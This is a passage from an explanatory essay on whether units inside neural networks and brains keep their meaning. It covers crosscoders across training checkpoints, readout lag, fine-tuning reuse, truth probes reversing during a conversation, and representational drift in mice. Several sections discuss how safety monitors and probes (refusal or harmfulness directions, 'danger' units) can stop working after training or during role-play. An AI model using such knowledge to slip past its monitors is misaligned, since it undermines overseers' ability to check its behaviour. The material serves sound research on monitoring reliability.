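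An engineer who chose a warning signal by finding what made the model refuse would probably have picked the refusal direction. That signal could stay low when the model recognised a request as harmful but complied anyway, which is when a warning would be most useful. The harmfulness direction is a better candidate, though a harmful request is not the same as a danger.

### How interventions can mislead

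An edit can fail even when the network uses the edited unit. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the colour of a disc at one layer, but the next layer changed it back because it still drew on unedited information about the board. The edit worked only after they repeated it at later layers. An edit can also fail because it covers too few positions in the text. In GPT-OSS, editing only a word's own vectors usually worked for changing its identity, but worked much less well for changing its role, because other words' vectors also carried information about the structure.

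Repeating an edit at every layer has the opposite risk, because a strong enough push might change the output even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. Chawla and colleagues steered all eight layers at once and warn that this "may over-intervene". The best protection is to compare the edit with an equally strong change elsewhere. In another experiment, Chawla and colleagues steered the components that seemed to determine which of two games the network was playing, and its predictions moved towards whichever game they chose. Steering a similar attention head instead did not shift the predictions.

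The effect of steering can also change during a conversation, so a test on single prompts may not hold later on.

Editing a direction can have the predicted effect even if the network never uses that direction. In the invented network below, an alarm sounds when the activations of neurons B and C add up to at least 1. Neuron C responds to fire and sets off the alarm. Neuron A also responds to fire but has no outgoing connections. Neuron B is connected to the alarm but is always zero in ordinary use.

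| Situation | A | B | C | B + C | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Off |
| Fire | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | On |
| No fire, with A and B each raised by 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | On |
| Fire, with A and B each lowered by 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Off |
| Fire, with A and B set to their usual no-fire values | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | On |

The direction A + B predicts fire perfectly, but only because it includes A. Raising it turns the alarm on and lowering it turns the alarm off, but only because it includes B. The direction therefore seems to pass both the correlation test and the intervention test, even though the network's real response to fire goes through C. The test in the last row reveals this mistake by using only values that occur in ordinary scenes. Replacing A and B with their values from a scene without fire leaves the alarm on, so neither was responsible for it.

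## Tracking units through training, fine-tuning and conversation

An intervention shows what a unit does in one network at one moment. Further training or a long conversation can change how the network responds, so an engineer who relies on that result has to allow for both.

Two things can change. The unit may come to respond to different inputs, or more strongly to the same ones. Its readouts, meaning the later parts of the network and any outside monitor that use its value, may also come to use that value differently. Suppose an alarm's signal is the fire unit's value multiplied by a weight. In March the value for a campfire is 2 and the weight is 1, so the signal is 2. By June the value is 3 and the weight is 1.5, so the signal is 4.5. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, divide this kind of change into three parts:

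change in signal = (change in value × old weight) + (old value × change in weight) + (change in value × change in weight)

Here that is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. Nobody could work out the three parts from the signal alone. The parts matter because an outside monitor's weights keep the values the engineer set, while training can adjust the network's own readouts to suit a changed unit. The network may then work as well as before while the monitor gets worse.

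### How a crosscoder compares saved versions

During training, developers save copies of the network called *checkpoints*. A *crosscoder* learns a single dictionary of features for all the checkpoints at once. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint would mean matching up their features afterwards, which is difficult because, as Paulo and Belrose found, even two autoencoders trained on the same network learn partly different features.

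Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, describe how it works. The researchers run the same text through every checkpoint and record the activity of the same layer in each. The crosscoder combines these recordings, **x**₁, **x**₂ and so on, into one list of feature strengths:

**f** = max(0, W₁**x**₁ + W₂**x**₂ + … + **b**)

It then rebuilds the recording from checkpoint t, using the same strengths but directions that belong to that checkpoint:

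**x̂**ₜ = f₁**d**₁ₜ + f₂**d**₂ₜ + … + **b**ₜ

Training penalises errors in the rebuilt recordings. It also penalises each feature's strength multiplied by the length of its direction, added up over the checkpoints. If a feature doesn't help to rebuild a checkpoint's activity, its direction there shrinks towards zero, so the lengths indicate which checkpoints contain the feature. For two checkpoints,

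share in the later checkpoint = length in the later / (length in the earlier + length in the later)

A fire feature with lengths of 0.2 and 0.8 has a share of 0.8, so it belongs mostly to the later checkpoint.

A crosscoder gives each feature a single strength on any given text, and all the checkpoints share it. A feature can therefore fade or point in a new direction, but it cannot respond to fires in one checkpoint and to sirens in the next. If a unit in the network changed in that way, the crosscoder would show one feature disappearing and another appearing. To detect the change, someone would have to notice that the new feature points in the same direction as the old one did.

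### From word endings to grammar

Bayazit and colleagues applied crosscoders to three language models with about a billion parameters each, choosing checkpoints where the model's performance or internal activity had changed a lot. One test was whether the model chose a verb that agreed with its subject. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. It then stayed roughly level until the last checkpoint, at 286 billion tokens.

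For each feature, the researchers estimated how much setting it to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the total over three checkpoints. The table gives the results for five features.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
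| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The features that mattered early tended to respond to particular words or pieces of words, and the later ones to whole grammatical classes. This is evidence that the model came to rely on a different set of features. Bayazit and colleagues describe the change as features evolving from one kind into the other, but "-ans" and "plural nouns for people" are separate entries in the dictionary, and the method could not have shown one turning into the other.

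These shares also don't show whether the units or their readouts changed. The "woman" feature might have weakened at 4 billion tokens and then recovered, or later layers might have temporarily stopped relying on it. The lengths of its directions would help distinguish these possibilities. The researchers also estimated the effects from gradients instead of switching every feature off. People wrote the descriptions after looking at the texts that activated each feature most.

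The model was about equally accurate after 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Most of the important features at those two checkpoints were shared, but many mattered at only one. Steady performance on a task is therefore poor evidence that the same units still produce it.

As BLOOM, a multilingual model, was trained, separate features for each language gave way to features that several languages shared. After 6 billion tokens of training, the feature for the main verb of a clause responded only to English. A feature for "boss", which was important at that checkpoint and later ones, responded to "jefe" in Spanish and "chefe" in Portuguese as well as to English words. The languages written in Latin script shared more of their ten most important features at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar. The features Hindi shared with the others were mostly for punctuation.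 An engineer who used English examples to label a fire unit early in such a model's training might have labelled one that only ever worked for English.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used crosscoders to study when features form. Most features began to form around one particular point in training, and more complex patterns emerged later. This fits earlier findings that transformers learn in two stages, which the paper calls a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase. Earlier research mentioned by He and colleagues describes a similar sequence, in which language models first predict words by how common they are, then by which word tends to follow which. A label given to a unit during the statistical phase may apply to little in the model later in training.

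### A neuron that grew

Unlike a crosscoder feature, a neuron keeps its place in the network throughout training, so we can say that the same neuron changed. Cammarata describes a neuron whose responses spread from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself". He calls this kind of growth *recursive generalization* and compares it to a tree branch growing smaller branches. In his account, the neuron keeps its old responses as it adds new ones, so its binding widens. The label "iy" would become too narrow, but it would still describe some of the inputs that activate the neuron.

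Cammarata and his co-authors suggested the idea in a little-noticed part of their 2021 paper on CLIP's neurons, before he had watched any neurons develop. He now says it "holds up everywhere I've seen". When he retrained the original InceptionV1 design and followed the least readable neurons he could find, he saw them spreading into neighbouring subjects. These are one researcher's observations, but they show a re-binding that a crosscoder would have split into separate features.

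The example shows what activates the neuron more than what the neuron adds to the model's running vector. The neuron could usefully add the same content for "diy" and "do it yourself", in which case its readouts would not need to change. This is less plausible for "iy", which also occurs in "Riyadh", so the neuron's output weights or its readouts probably changed at some point as well.

### Readouts that lag behind

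A language model's last step is itself a readout. It scores each token by multiplying the final vector by that token's row in a table of weights. Training changes this table along with the rest of the network, but He and colleagues found that the table changes on a different schedule.

Their example is the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". Less than 1% of the way through training, Pythia-1B scored "is" higher than "are". When the researchers multiplied the same vector by the table from the end of training, "are" scored higher, so the difference must have come from the readout.

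They also trained linear probes to tell from the final vector whether the subject was singular or plural. In Pythia-6.9B, after 512 training steps (about 0.4% of the total), the probe was almost perfect, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. The best choice that any table from the other intermediate checkpoints could produce was also at chance. Probes given only the prompt's words, or random numbers, stayed near chance too, so the probe is unlikely to have supplied the answer itself. The network had a direction for plural subjects before its output used it.

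The table's rows became organised around the same time. WordNet is a database that sorts English words into broad categories such as animals. He and colleagues trained probes to recognise 35 of these categories from the rows of Pythia-160M's table. The probes' median accuracy rose from 50% at the start of the model's training to 87% at the end, and they could recognise all 35 categories by step 1,000.

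Swapping tables between checkpoints is not always a clean test. On sentences like the one about the keys, the final table raised the early model's accuracy from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 56.6% when the researchers first rotated the final table to match the early one as closely as possible. The improvement therefore depended on how the two tables were oriented, and it is unclear how much of it had to do with singular and plural. The results for ordinary text are more convincing. Using the table from step 1,000 with vectors from step 256 lowered the average surprisal of the next token by 1.50 nats, making its typical probability about 4.5 times as high. Later tables still did better after rotation in all nine languages tested.

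To test whether the table's learning speed set the timing, the researchers trained small models that differed only in that speed. When the table learned faster, the model's output caught up sooner with what probes could find in its vectors, and the final prediction errors were almost the same. Each setting had only one run, and the models had 31 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to large ones.

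Most of this lag disappears early in training. After that, each checkpoint's vectors work best with its own table or a neighbouring one. Engineers who work with finished models can mostly ignore the lag, but it matters to those who inspect early checkpoints to forecast a model's abilities. If they tested only the model's answers, they could conclude that it had no unit for danger when it had one that did not yet affect its answers.

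### What fine-tuning reuses

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original, and found that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in earlier training. In their companion post, they had found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers of a model. A reused neuron can therefore contribute to new behaviour without later layers having to learn a new way to interpret its output.

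Even when fine-tuning reuses a neuron, the inputs that activate it can change. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot to give more safety warnings, and a neuron that already made words about burning more likely now also activates for questions about barbecues. The neuron would still add the same content, and later layers would use it in the same way, but its activity would no longer be good evidence that the text describes a fire. A label based on what the neuron adds would still be accurate after fine-tuning, but one based on what activates it would need checking.

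*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) located the neurons most responsible for safe answers by comparing activity while models generated text, then tested their effect by patching in different values. It reports that about 5% of neurons qualified in several widely used models. Many of these neurons also mattered for helpfulness, but the two goals required different patterns of activity from them. This is compatible with reuse, but it makes monitoring harder because a neuron may keep its function while a value that used to indicate trouble becomes common.

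The main evidence against reuse comes from crosscoders that compare a model before and after chat training. Some of their features had a direction in the chat model and none in the original, which suggested that fine-tuning had created new concepts. But the penalty on the length of the directions can produce this result by itself. Suppose a feature for warnings has strength 1, and contributes activity of size 0.2 in the original model and 1 in the chat model. The crosscoder chooses a length n for each model that minimises

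(size of the activity − n)² + 0.4n

The best lengths are 0 for the original and 0.8 for the chat model. The feature's share in the chat model is therefore 0.8 / (0 + 0.8) = 1, which implies that the original lacked the feature, when it actually had a fifth as much of it as the chat model. In a comparison of the original and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder often made this kind of mistake. A version that keeps only the strongest features, instead of penalising strength, made far fewer. Fine-tuning may well create some new features, but a crosscoder's list of them is likely to include some that the original already had.

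A network can change more when it learns a series of different tasks and forgets the earlier ones. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) models this with features and the *readers* that use them. In a simplified setting where the researchers knew the features in advance, greater depth made forgetting worse. For real networks, the paper uses crosscoders to approximate the features, and treats a feature's direction at each stage of training as its current position. Under this model, a network could lose the skill of raising the alarm while its fire unit remains intact, because the unit has turned away from the direction its readers use. The engineer's old probe might then miss the unit, though a probe trained on the new version would find it.

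### A direction that reverses during a conversation

A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but its activations depend on everything earlier in the conversation, so the inputs that produce a high value along a direction can change.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They looked for a direction that distinguishes true answers from false ones. A language model wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was true. "Yes" was therefore true as often as "no", so a direction that only tracked the word "yes" could not have separated true answers from false ones.

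The researchers added both possible answers to each question in turn, as though the model had given them, and recorded the model's vectors at the word "Yes" or "No". They used 90% of the general questions to train a linear classifier, which gives an answer a high score if it looks true and a low score if it looks false. They kept the other 10% for testing. Writing φ for the score, they then calculated

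margin = sum over all questions of [φ(true answer) − φ(false answer)]

If "Yes" scores 3 and "No" scores −2 on the question "Is ice frozen water?", the question adds 5 to the margin. If "Yes" scores −1 and "No" scores 2 later in a conversation, it adds −3. Raising or lowering both scores equally doesn't change the margin, so a negative margin means that false answers now score higher overall than true ones.

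A simple prompt produced such a swap. The user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of the real answers. Two examples followed, including one in which the model's scripted reply was that the Earth is larger than the sun. The announcement greatly reduced the margin for general science questions, and the examples made it negative. A direction for ethical answers also reversed, as did both directions in another model, Qwen3 14B.

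Perhaps the direction had always tracked the answer that suited the situation rather than the true one. The two are usually the same, because developers train chatbots to answer truthfully. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the direction with opposite-day versions of the general questions added to the training data. The new direction had to pick out true answers even when the prompt called for false ones, and they used it in the remaining experiments.

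They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One, from earlier research, was about the model's own consciousness. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, but for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences), it became negative. The effect was similar when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation. The reversal appeared in every layer where the researchers could reliably read factuality, from about a third of the way through the model onward.

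The model's own answers changed too. The table gives the share it answered correctly.

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The consciousness questions are a debatable test of factuality because people disagree about some of the answers. Lampinen and colleagues included the chakras conversation partly because its claims are more clearly false, and it produced the more extreme change.

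### Stories, arguments and corrections

A text can contain strange claims without having this effect. When the user asked for a science fiction story and the model's reply was one about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about that subject hardly changed. A story about a language model that shares the tested model's name and becomes conscious had a somewhat larger effect, but it was still much weaker than the effect of the conversations.

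In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user asks for a review of the earlier replies and the model criticises them. This moved the margin for chakra questions a long way back towards the true answers, but it stayed negative. The exchange also lowered the margin for general questions, which the researchers had not expected, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

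The reversals were slightly weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change. The smaller model may be worse at following a long conversation. Whatever the reason, a probe that works reliably in a small model could fail in a larger one.

Contrast-consistent search, another method of finding the direction, looks for one along which the answers "yes" and "no" to the same question are consistently opposed, without using labels for true and false. Directions found this way showed similar reversals on the topic of the conversation, and after a long conversation they often did worse than guessing even on general facts.

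Lampinen and colleagues also tested steering with a different direction, which they read just before the model answered. With no earlier conversation, pushing the model along this direction made it answer "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it answer "no" more often to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, the push still had its usual effect. The later layers had the same weights in every case, but their response to the same push depended on the rest of the conversation.

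These experiments don't show that a single unit changed in both respects. The direction that reversed came from the vectors at the answer, when the answer was already fixed, so it could not have caused that answer. The researchers also tested only a few conversations, because each needed its own set of questions.

### Familiar words on an unfamiliar grid

Lampinen and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Park and colleagues (2025), in which a model picked up a new arrangement of familiar words from its prompt. Here is an invented grid of the same kind:

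| | | |
|---|---|---|
| fire | apple | river |
| sand | bird | milk |
| box | water | sock |

A random walk starts on one square and keeps moving to a neighbouring one. The prompt lists the words it passes: "fire, apple, bird, water, box" and so on, but does not include the grid. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer from the list which words are neighbours. As it did so in the experiment, its vectors for the words took on the arrangement of the grid. In the example above, "fire" would end up close to "apple" and "sand".

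In this prompt, "fire" is the name of a square. Someone who identified the model's fire category by its closeness to "smoke" and "burn" in ordinary text would find that the word's vector had moved. But a probe could still read the ordinary meaning along some other direction. The result is strong evidence against assuming that the same words stay close together in every context, and weaker evidence against relying on a particular probe.

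Lampinen and colleagues point out that the reversals in their own study took less text, and that the text was much more like what people write to chatbots.

### Did the category move, or was the label wrong?

One could say that Gemma has a direction for truth and that the chakras conversation moved false claims to its true side, or that "truth" was never the right label for the direction. Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation based on role play, which might suggest the label "what the current speaker holds to be true".

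That label fits most of the results even if what the direction represents never changed. On opposite day, the speaker says false things without believing them, so a direction for the speaker's beliefs can still pick out the true answers, as the refitted direction was made to do. In the argument, the speakers hold opposite views, and the margin swings with each turn. A conversation about consciousness doesn't commit the speaker to a new view on whether sound travels in a vacuum, and someone who has just told a story about people living inside the sun doesn't usually believe it.

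Nanda and colleagues resolved the similar case of Othello-GPT by replacing the label "black" with "mine". Nobody has yet shown that "the speaker's beliefs" works as well as a label here. It also doesn't fit the review at the end of the chakras conversation well. A speaker who has just rejected those claims should hold the true view of chakras again, but the margin stayed below zero. There is also no obvious reason why the margin for general facts should have fallen.

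Researchers can easily rescue any label by widening it after each failure, so the new label needs a test that played no part in choosing it. For example, the model could speak as a sincere believer in a flat Earth in one conversation, and as a swindler who sells flat-Earth maps he knows are wrong in another. If the direction tracks what the speaker believes, the answers about the Earth's shape should switch sides in the first conversation but not in the second.

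A wrong label is a much less plausible explanation for changes during training. Cammarata's neuron developed as its network's weights changed, and there is no reason to think it was already a "do it yourself" neuron when it responded only to "iy". Within a conversation the weights are fixed, so a better label may cover every case.

The two explanations call for different fixes. If the category moves, an engineer has to recalibrate the monitor during the conversation. If the label was wrong, the monitor may be measuring something steadily, but the engineer has to stop treating it as a measure of truth. A unit labelled "danger" could also be mislabelled if it tracks what the speaker considers dangerous. In a role play where the model speaks as a chemist who is sure that some fumes are harmless, that unit would stay low even if the fumes would harm the user.

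## Evidence from brains: stable cells and drifting codes

People and animals are the standard examples of grounded systems. Philosophers disagree about what connects a person's idea of fire to fires, but few doubt that something does. We can therefore use brains to test whether grounding requires each unit to keep the same category. If an animal's brain cells change what they respond to while the animal still recognises things and acts correctly, grounding can't require every cell to keep the same category.

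### Cells that respond to a person

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and fine wires at the tips can pick up the activity of single cells. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded this way from eight patients, in a region important for memory. They showed each patient about 90 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. Soon afterwards they showed several different pictures of whatever had made a cell respond.

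In one patient, a cell responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, but hardly at all to the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name, but not to pictures of anyone else dressed as Catwoman. A photograph and a written name share no visual features that could explain these responses. Researchers now call such cells *concept cells*.

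In a third recording, a few neighbouring cells that the electrode couldn't separate responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera", and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient mistook for the Sydney Opera House. The patient's answers suggest that "what this person takes to be the Sydney Opera House" is a better label for the cells than "either of two buildings". Someone who looked only at the pictures might have chosen the second label, as in Dretske's disjunction problem.

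Of 993 recordings from single cells or small groups, 132 showed a response to at least one picture. Of these 132, 51 showed a response to different pictures of the same person or thing, and eight showed a response to a person or thing and also to its name. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that any cell stood for only one person. They had about half an hour with each patient per session, and finding a picture that activated a cell so quickly suggests that the cell would also respond to things they never showed. "Jennifer Aniston" is the best match for a cell among the pictures tested, just as "fire" may be only the best match for an extracted feature among the inputs someone inspected.

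### How long concept cells keep their category

The 2005 sessions were too short to test stability over days. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, followed cells in 17 patients from one evening to the next morning. The patients learned a simple story built from pictures that had activated their cells. In 86 recordings, the cells responded to exactly one picture and to its written name. This count includes cells that responded in the evening or the morning, so it does not show how many kept their response overnight. The paper's examples include cells that responded to the same picture over almost 24 hours. Concept cells in two of the three brain areas studied also became more active when patients recalled the item, before its picture appeared.

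The electrodes in the 2005 study stayed in place for only 7 to 10 days, too short a time to show whether the Aniston cell would still respond to her a year later. The evidence covering the longest period comes from monkeys. The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain* describes a 2014 study in which cells that respond to faces kept the same responses for up to a year.

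Concept cells can also gain categories quickly. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, taught patients to associate a picture of a person with a picture of an unrelated place. Within a few trials, many cells that had responded to one of the two pictures began responding to the other. In about half the cases, the new response came as quickly as the old one, according to a review by Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*. This suggests that the patient wasn't just being reminded of the first picture, which should take extra time. Like Cammarata's "diy" neuron, these cells seem to have widened their binding while keeping the old one.

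Some researchers think concept cells respond to shared visual features instead of learned associations. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study behind this view showed each picture only once and used a weak threshold for a response. They have a stake in the dispute, since Quian Quiroga helped discover concept cells, but the cells' responses to written names support their view.

### A maze the mice had already mastered

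In some other parts of the brain, cells change much more. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) trained five mice to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. White walls at the start meant the reward was to the left, and black walls meant it was to the right. Once the mice were nearly perfect, the researchers tracked the same cells for about a month in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps turn sights into actions.

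On any one day, about 29% of the active cells distinguished white-left runs from black-right runs. Only about 2% of cells did so on every day the researchers could identify them. After about 20 days, most cells whose activity had predictably followed the task or the mouse's behaviour had lost or changed that relation. Neuroscientists call this change *representational drift*.

Most cells gained or lost a preference, and only 4.7% switched from preferring one kind of run to preferring the other. A readout with fixed weights tolerates lost preferences better than switched ones. Suppose a readout adds up ten cells that are active for white walls and subtracts ten that are active for black walls, so white walls give 10. If six cells in each group fall silent, white walls give 4, which is still positive. If six in each group switch preference instead, white walls give 4 − 6 = −2, and the mouse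 turns the wrong way. In the recordings, a classifier trained on one day still did better than chance more than a week later, though its accuracy fell over time.

The drifting cells probably helped the mice perform the task. When the researchers suppressed activity in this region in other mice, performance fell from about 85% correct to just above chance, although the suppression may have affected neighbouring areas too. When two of the original mice learned new wall patterns, the cells that responded to them tended to be ones that had recently responded to the old patterns.

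### A smell that means a shock

Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, found even greater change in the piriform cortex, which many researchers had thought determines which smell an animal perceives. They followed 379 cells in six mice for 32 days, presenting four or eight neutral smells every eighth day. Only 2.8% of the cells kept stable responses. A classifier trained on the first day performed close to chance by the last. The accuracy of a version that used only the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff fell from 74% to 33%, where guessing would give 25%. But about as many cells responded to smells on the last day as on the first, and classifiers trained and tested on the same day remained nearly as accurate.

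The researchers then gave five mice a foot shock with one smell and no shock with another, eight times each in a single session. The mice retreated from the shock-paired smell for the rest of the experiment. If a smell's importance stabilised its code, the pattern of activity for the shock-paired smell should have drifted more slowly than the others. In the table, 0° means no change between days beyond the usual variation between trials, and 90° means the patterns are unrelated.

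| Smell | Average drift per day |
|---|---|
| Paired with a shock | 1.2° |
| Presented in the same session without a shock | 0.9° |
| Neutral | 1.0° |
| Presented every day | 0.4° |
| Unfamiliar, in the same mice as the daily smells | 0.9° |
| Formerly presented every day, after daily exposure stopped | 1.0° |

The shock made no detectable difference, although with only five mice a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Daily exposure more than halved the drift, but only while the exposure continued.

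Even the code for a smell paired with a shock drifted. An alarm wired to the cells that responded to that smell on the first day would have been nearly useless a month later, although the mice still retreated from the smell. Repetition slowed the drift, but most real dangers are rare, and a mouse that met a predator every day would be killed before its code for the predator's smell stabilised.

But these were smell cells, and the category "danger" may depend on other cells. The olfactory bulb, an earlier stage of smell processing, also sends signals directly to part of the amygdala, which helps link sensations to fear, so a stable danger unit could exist there. The experiment therefore shows that the code for a dangerous *thing* can drift while the mice still respond to it as dangerous. It did not test whether the mice needed the piriform cortex to retreat, so it is weaker evidence than the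 maze experiment that an animal can rely on drifting cells.

### How behaviour stays the same

Part of the olfactory system may be stable enough to guide behaviour. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports recordings from 126 cells, made four weeks apart. In awake mice, a classifier's accuracy fell from 52% to 33%, still well above chance. Schoonover and colleagues suggest that another region could combine this steadier signal with the drifting one.

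A small group of stable cells explains the maze results less well. Driscoll and colleagues compared the 20 most consistent cells with the 20 least consistent. Through most of the maze, the least consistent cells better indicated the type of run, even for a classifier trained a few days earlier. The most consistent cells did well mainly near the final turn. Stability can also depend on what a cell responds to. In *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, the same mouse cells responded steadily to simple stripes, but their responses to a film drifted, and eye movements couldn't explain the difference.

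Relations between patterns may also persist while individual responses change. Roth and Merriam (2023), in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, analysed brain scans taken over many months as people looked at natural scenes. Responses drifted, but the differences between the patterns for different pictures stayed the same. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* describes earlier evidence that drift within a region resembles a rotation, like the 45-degree rotation between the two invented networks described above. In the piriform cortex, the relations between the patterns for different smells drifted too. But Schoonover and colleagues chose very different smells, and scans average over huge numbers of cells, so this result may not conflict with Roth and Merriam's.

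A readout with fixed weights would fail after such a rotation, even though the relations persist. To keep working, the readout would have to rotate as well or use only the relations.

The third explanation is that readouts keep relearning. Driscoll and colleagues think a fixed readout could do better than chance in a simple choice between left and right, but a more accurate one would probably have to change along with the cells. It could lag behind them and still work, because the cells change little from one day to the next. They add that an animal might lose an association it doesn't practise, because its readout would fall too far behind.

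The shock experiment is hard to explain with a simple version of this idea, because the mice received shocks in only one session and so had no new shocks to correct the readout. Schoonover and colleagues mention the steadier signal from the bulb and the brain's replay of past activity as other possible sources of correction, so the explanations may work together. If a stable signal does correct the others, the mouse results would show that not every unit has to keep its category, though some part of the system might still have to.

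### Does the brain drift, or does the animal?

Some apparent drift could come from changes outside the recorded cells, such as a mouse running faster than it did last week or noticing a new smell in the room. Live Science's *Memories aren't static in the brain* reports that some scientists raised this objection after a 2013 study of the mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation.

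*Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) tested whether differences in the surroundings or the animals' behaviour affected the rate of drift, using a virtual reality system that controlled what several of the senses received. It found no detectable effect. IFLScience's article on the study, *Memories of places drift in the brain*, reports that of 391 cells that responded to particular locations on the first day, only 164 (42%) responded to the same locations on the fifth. The cells that were easiest to activate drifted least.

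Behaviour may still matter in other regions. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* argues that some drift comes from changes in how an animal takes in a scene. When a mouse looks at a different part of the same picture, its visual cortex receives different input. Driscoll and colleagues had tried to rule out a similar effect by modelling how each cell's activity depended on the mouse's running, position and other features of the task. They still found large changes over weeks.

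The strongest evidence that the brain itself contributes to drift comes from an experiment that changed drift directly. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) recorded from one area of the hippocampus while inhibiting cells that send signals to it. Drift fell markedly in familiar virtual environments. They also found that drift occurred mostly around the transitions between episodes instead of building up continuously.

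The Transmitter reports a poll of about 100 neuroscientists at a four-day meeting on drift. Before the talks, five voted that drift was largely a measurement artefact or the result of weak analysis. By the end, nobody definitively held that view. One participant, David Leopold, doubted that "drift" was a single phenomenon, since brains constantly adapt and there was never much reason to expect unchanging responses. He objects more to the name than to the recordings, and a fixed label that an engineer gave a cell would become inaccurate whether or not the changes are called drift.

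### Networks whose weights don't change

Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel, in *Statistical learning and representational drift*, attribute drift to constant changes in synapses, the connections between brain cells. The nearest equivalent in an artificial network is its weights, which normally stay fixed once training ends. Such a network can't drift as a mouse's brain does, because the same input will give its units the same values a month later, apart from small rounding differences. Unit values can change during a conversation because of the earlier text, which is more like what happens in a mouse's brain when it looks at a different part of a picture than when its synapses change.

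The comparison is closer when developers train a network further. An outside monitor that isn't retrained is then like the classifier trained on the first day of the smell experiment. But a drift rate measured in degrees per day can't predict how much a network will change in a burst of training. The mouse results also don't show that repeating examples of fire during training would stabilise a unit that stands for fire.

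Schoonover and colleagues could follow only a few hundred cells, so a stable signal may have been present in cells they didn't record. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit and compare the responses to the same input before and after an update. If the unit that stood for fire has changed, they can search the whole network for another.

The mice were also easier to interpret because they were clearly in contact with smells and walls, even without the evidence from the recordings, and their retreats and turns showed that this contact had continued. Whether a text-trained network has such contact is disputed, so finding that its units drift as a mouse's cells do would not show that the network is grounded too.

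## Whether re-binding counts as grounding

The mice in the maze experiment kept turning the correct way while the cells that distinguished white walls from black ones changed. If the mice stayed grounded, grounding is compatible with at least some re-binding. But a unit's label can stop fitting for several reasons, and some of them damage the system's connection with the world.

### Five reasons a label can stop fitting

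If an engineer's label "fire" no longer fits a unit, the unit itself may not have changed. The engineer may just have found a better description, as Nanda and colleagues did when they replaced "black" with "mine" in their analysis of Othello-GPT. Relabelling happens outside the system, so it doesn't affect whether the system is grounded.

Alternatively, someone may have swapped the fire unit with another unit, with each keeping all its connections. The network would then behave exactly as before, and only the engineer's list of labels would be out of date.

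Drift has a similar result, but nobody moves the connections. The unit gradually changes category, and its readouts have to adjust by learning.

A category can also get a new word. A household robot that moves from London to Paris has to say "feu" where it used to say "fire". Its fire unit still responds to the same fires, and only the unit's binding to a word has changed.

A change in a unit's category is harmful when nothing that uses the unit adjusts to it. If the fire unit begins to respond to water instead but still triggers the fire alarm, the alarm will go off near water and stay silent in a fire.

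### Three units, three categories and three words

A small invented system shows the difference exactly. Each scene contains either a fire, water or a cliff edge, and never more than one. These three categories are equally common. The system has three units and three words. Its *sensing matrix*, S, has a row for each unit and a column for each category, with a 1 where the category activates the unit and a 0 elsewhere. Its *naming matrix*, W, has a row for each word and a column for each unit, with a 1 where the unit produces the word. The product WS gives the word the system produces for each category.

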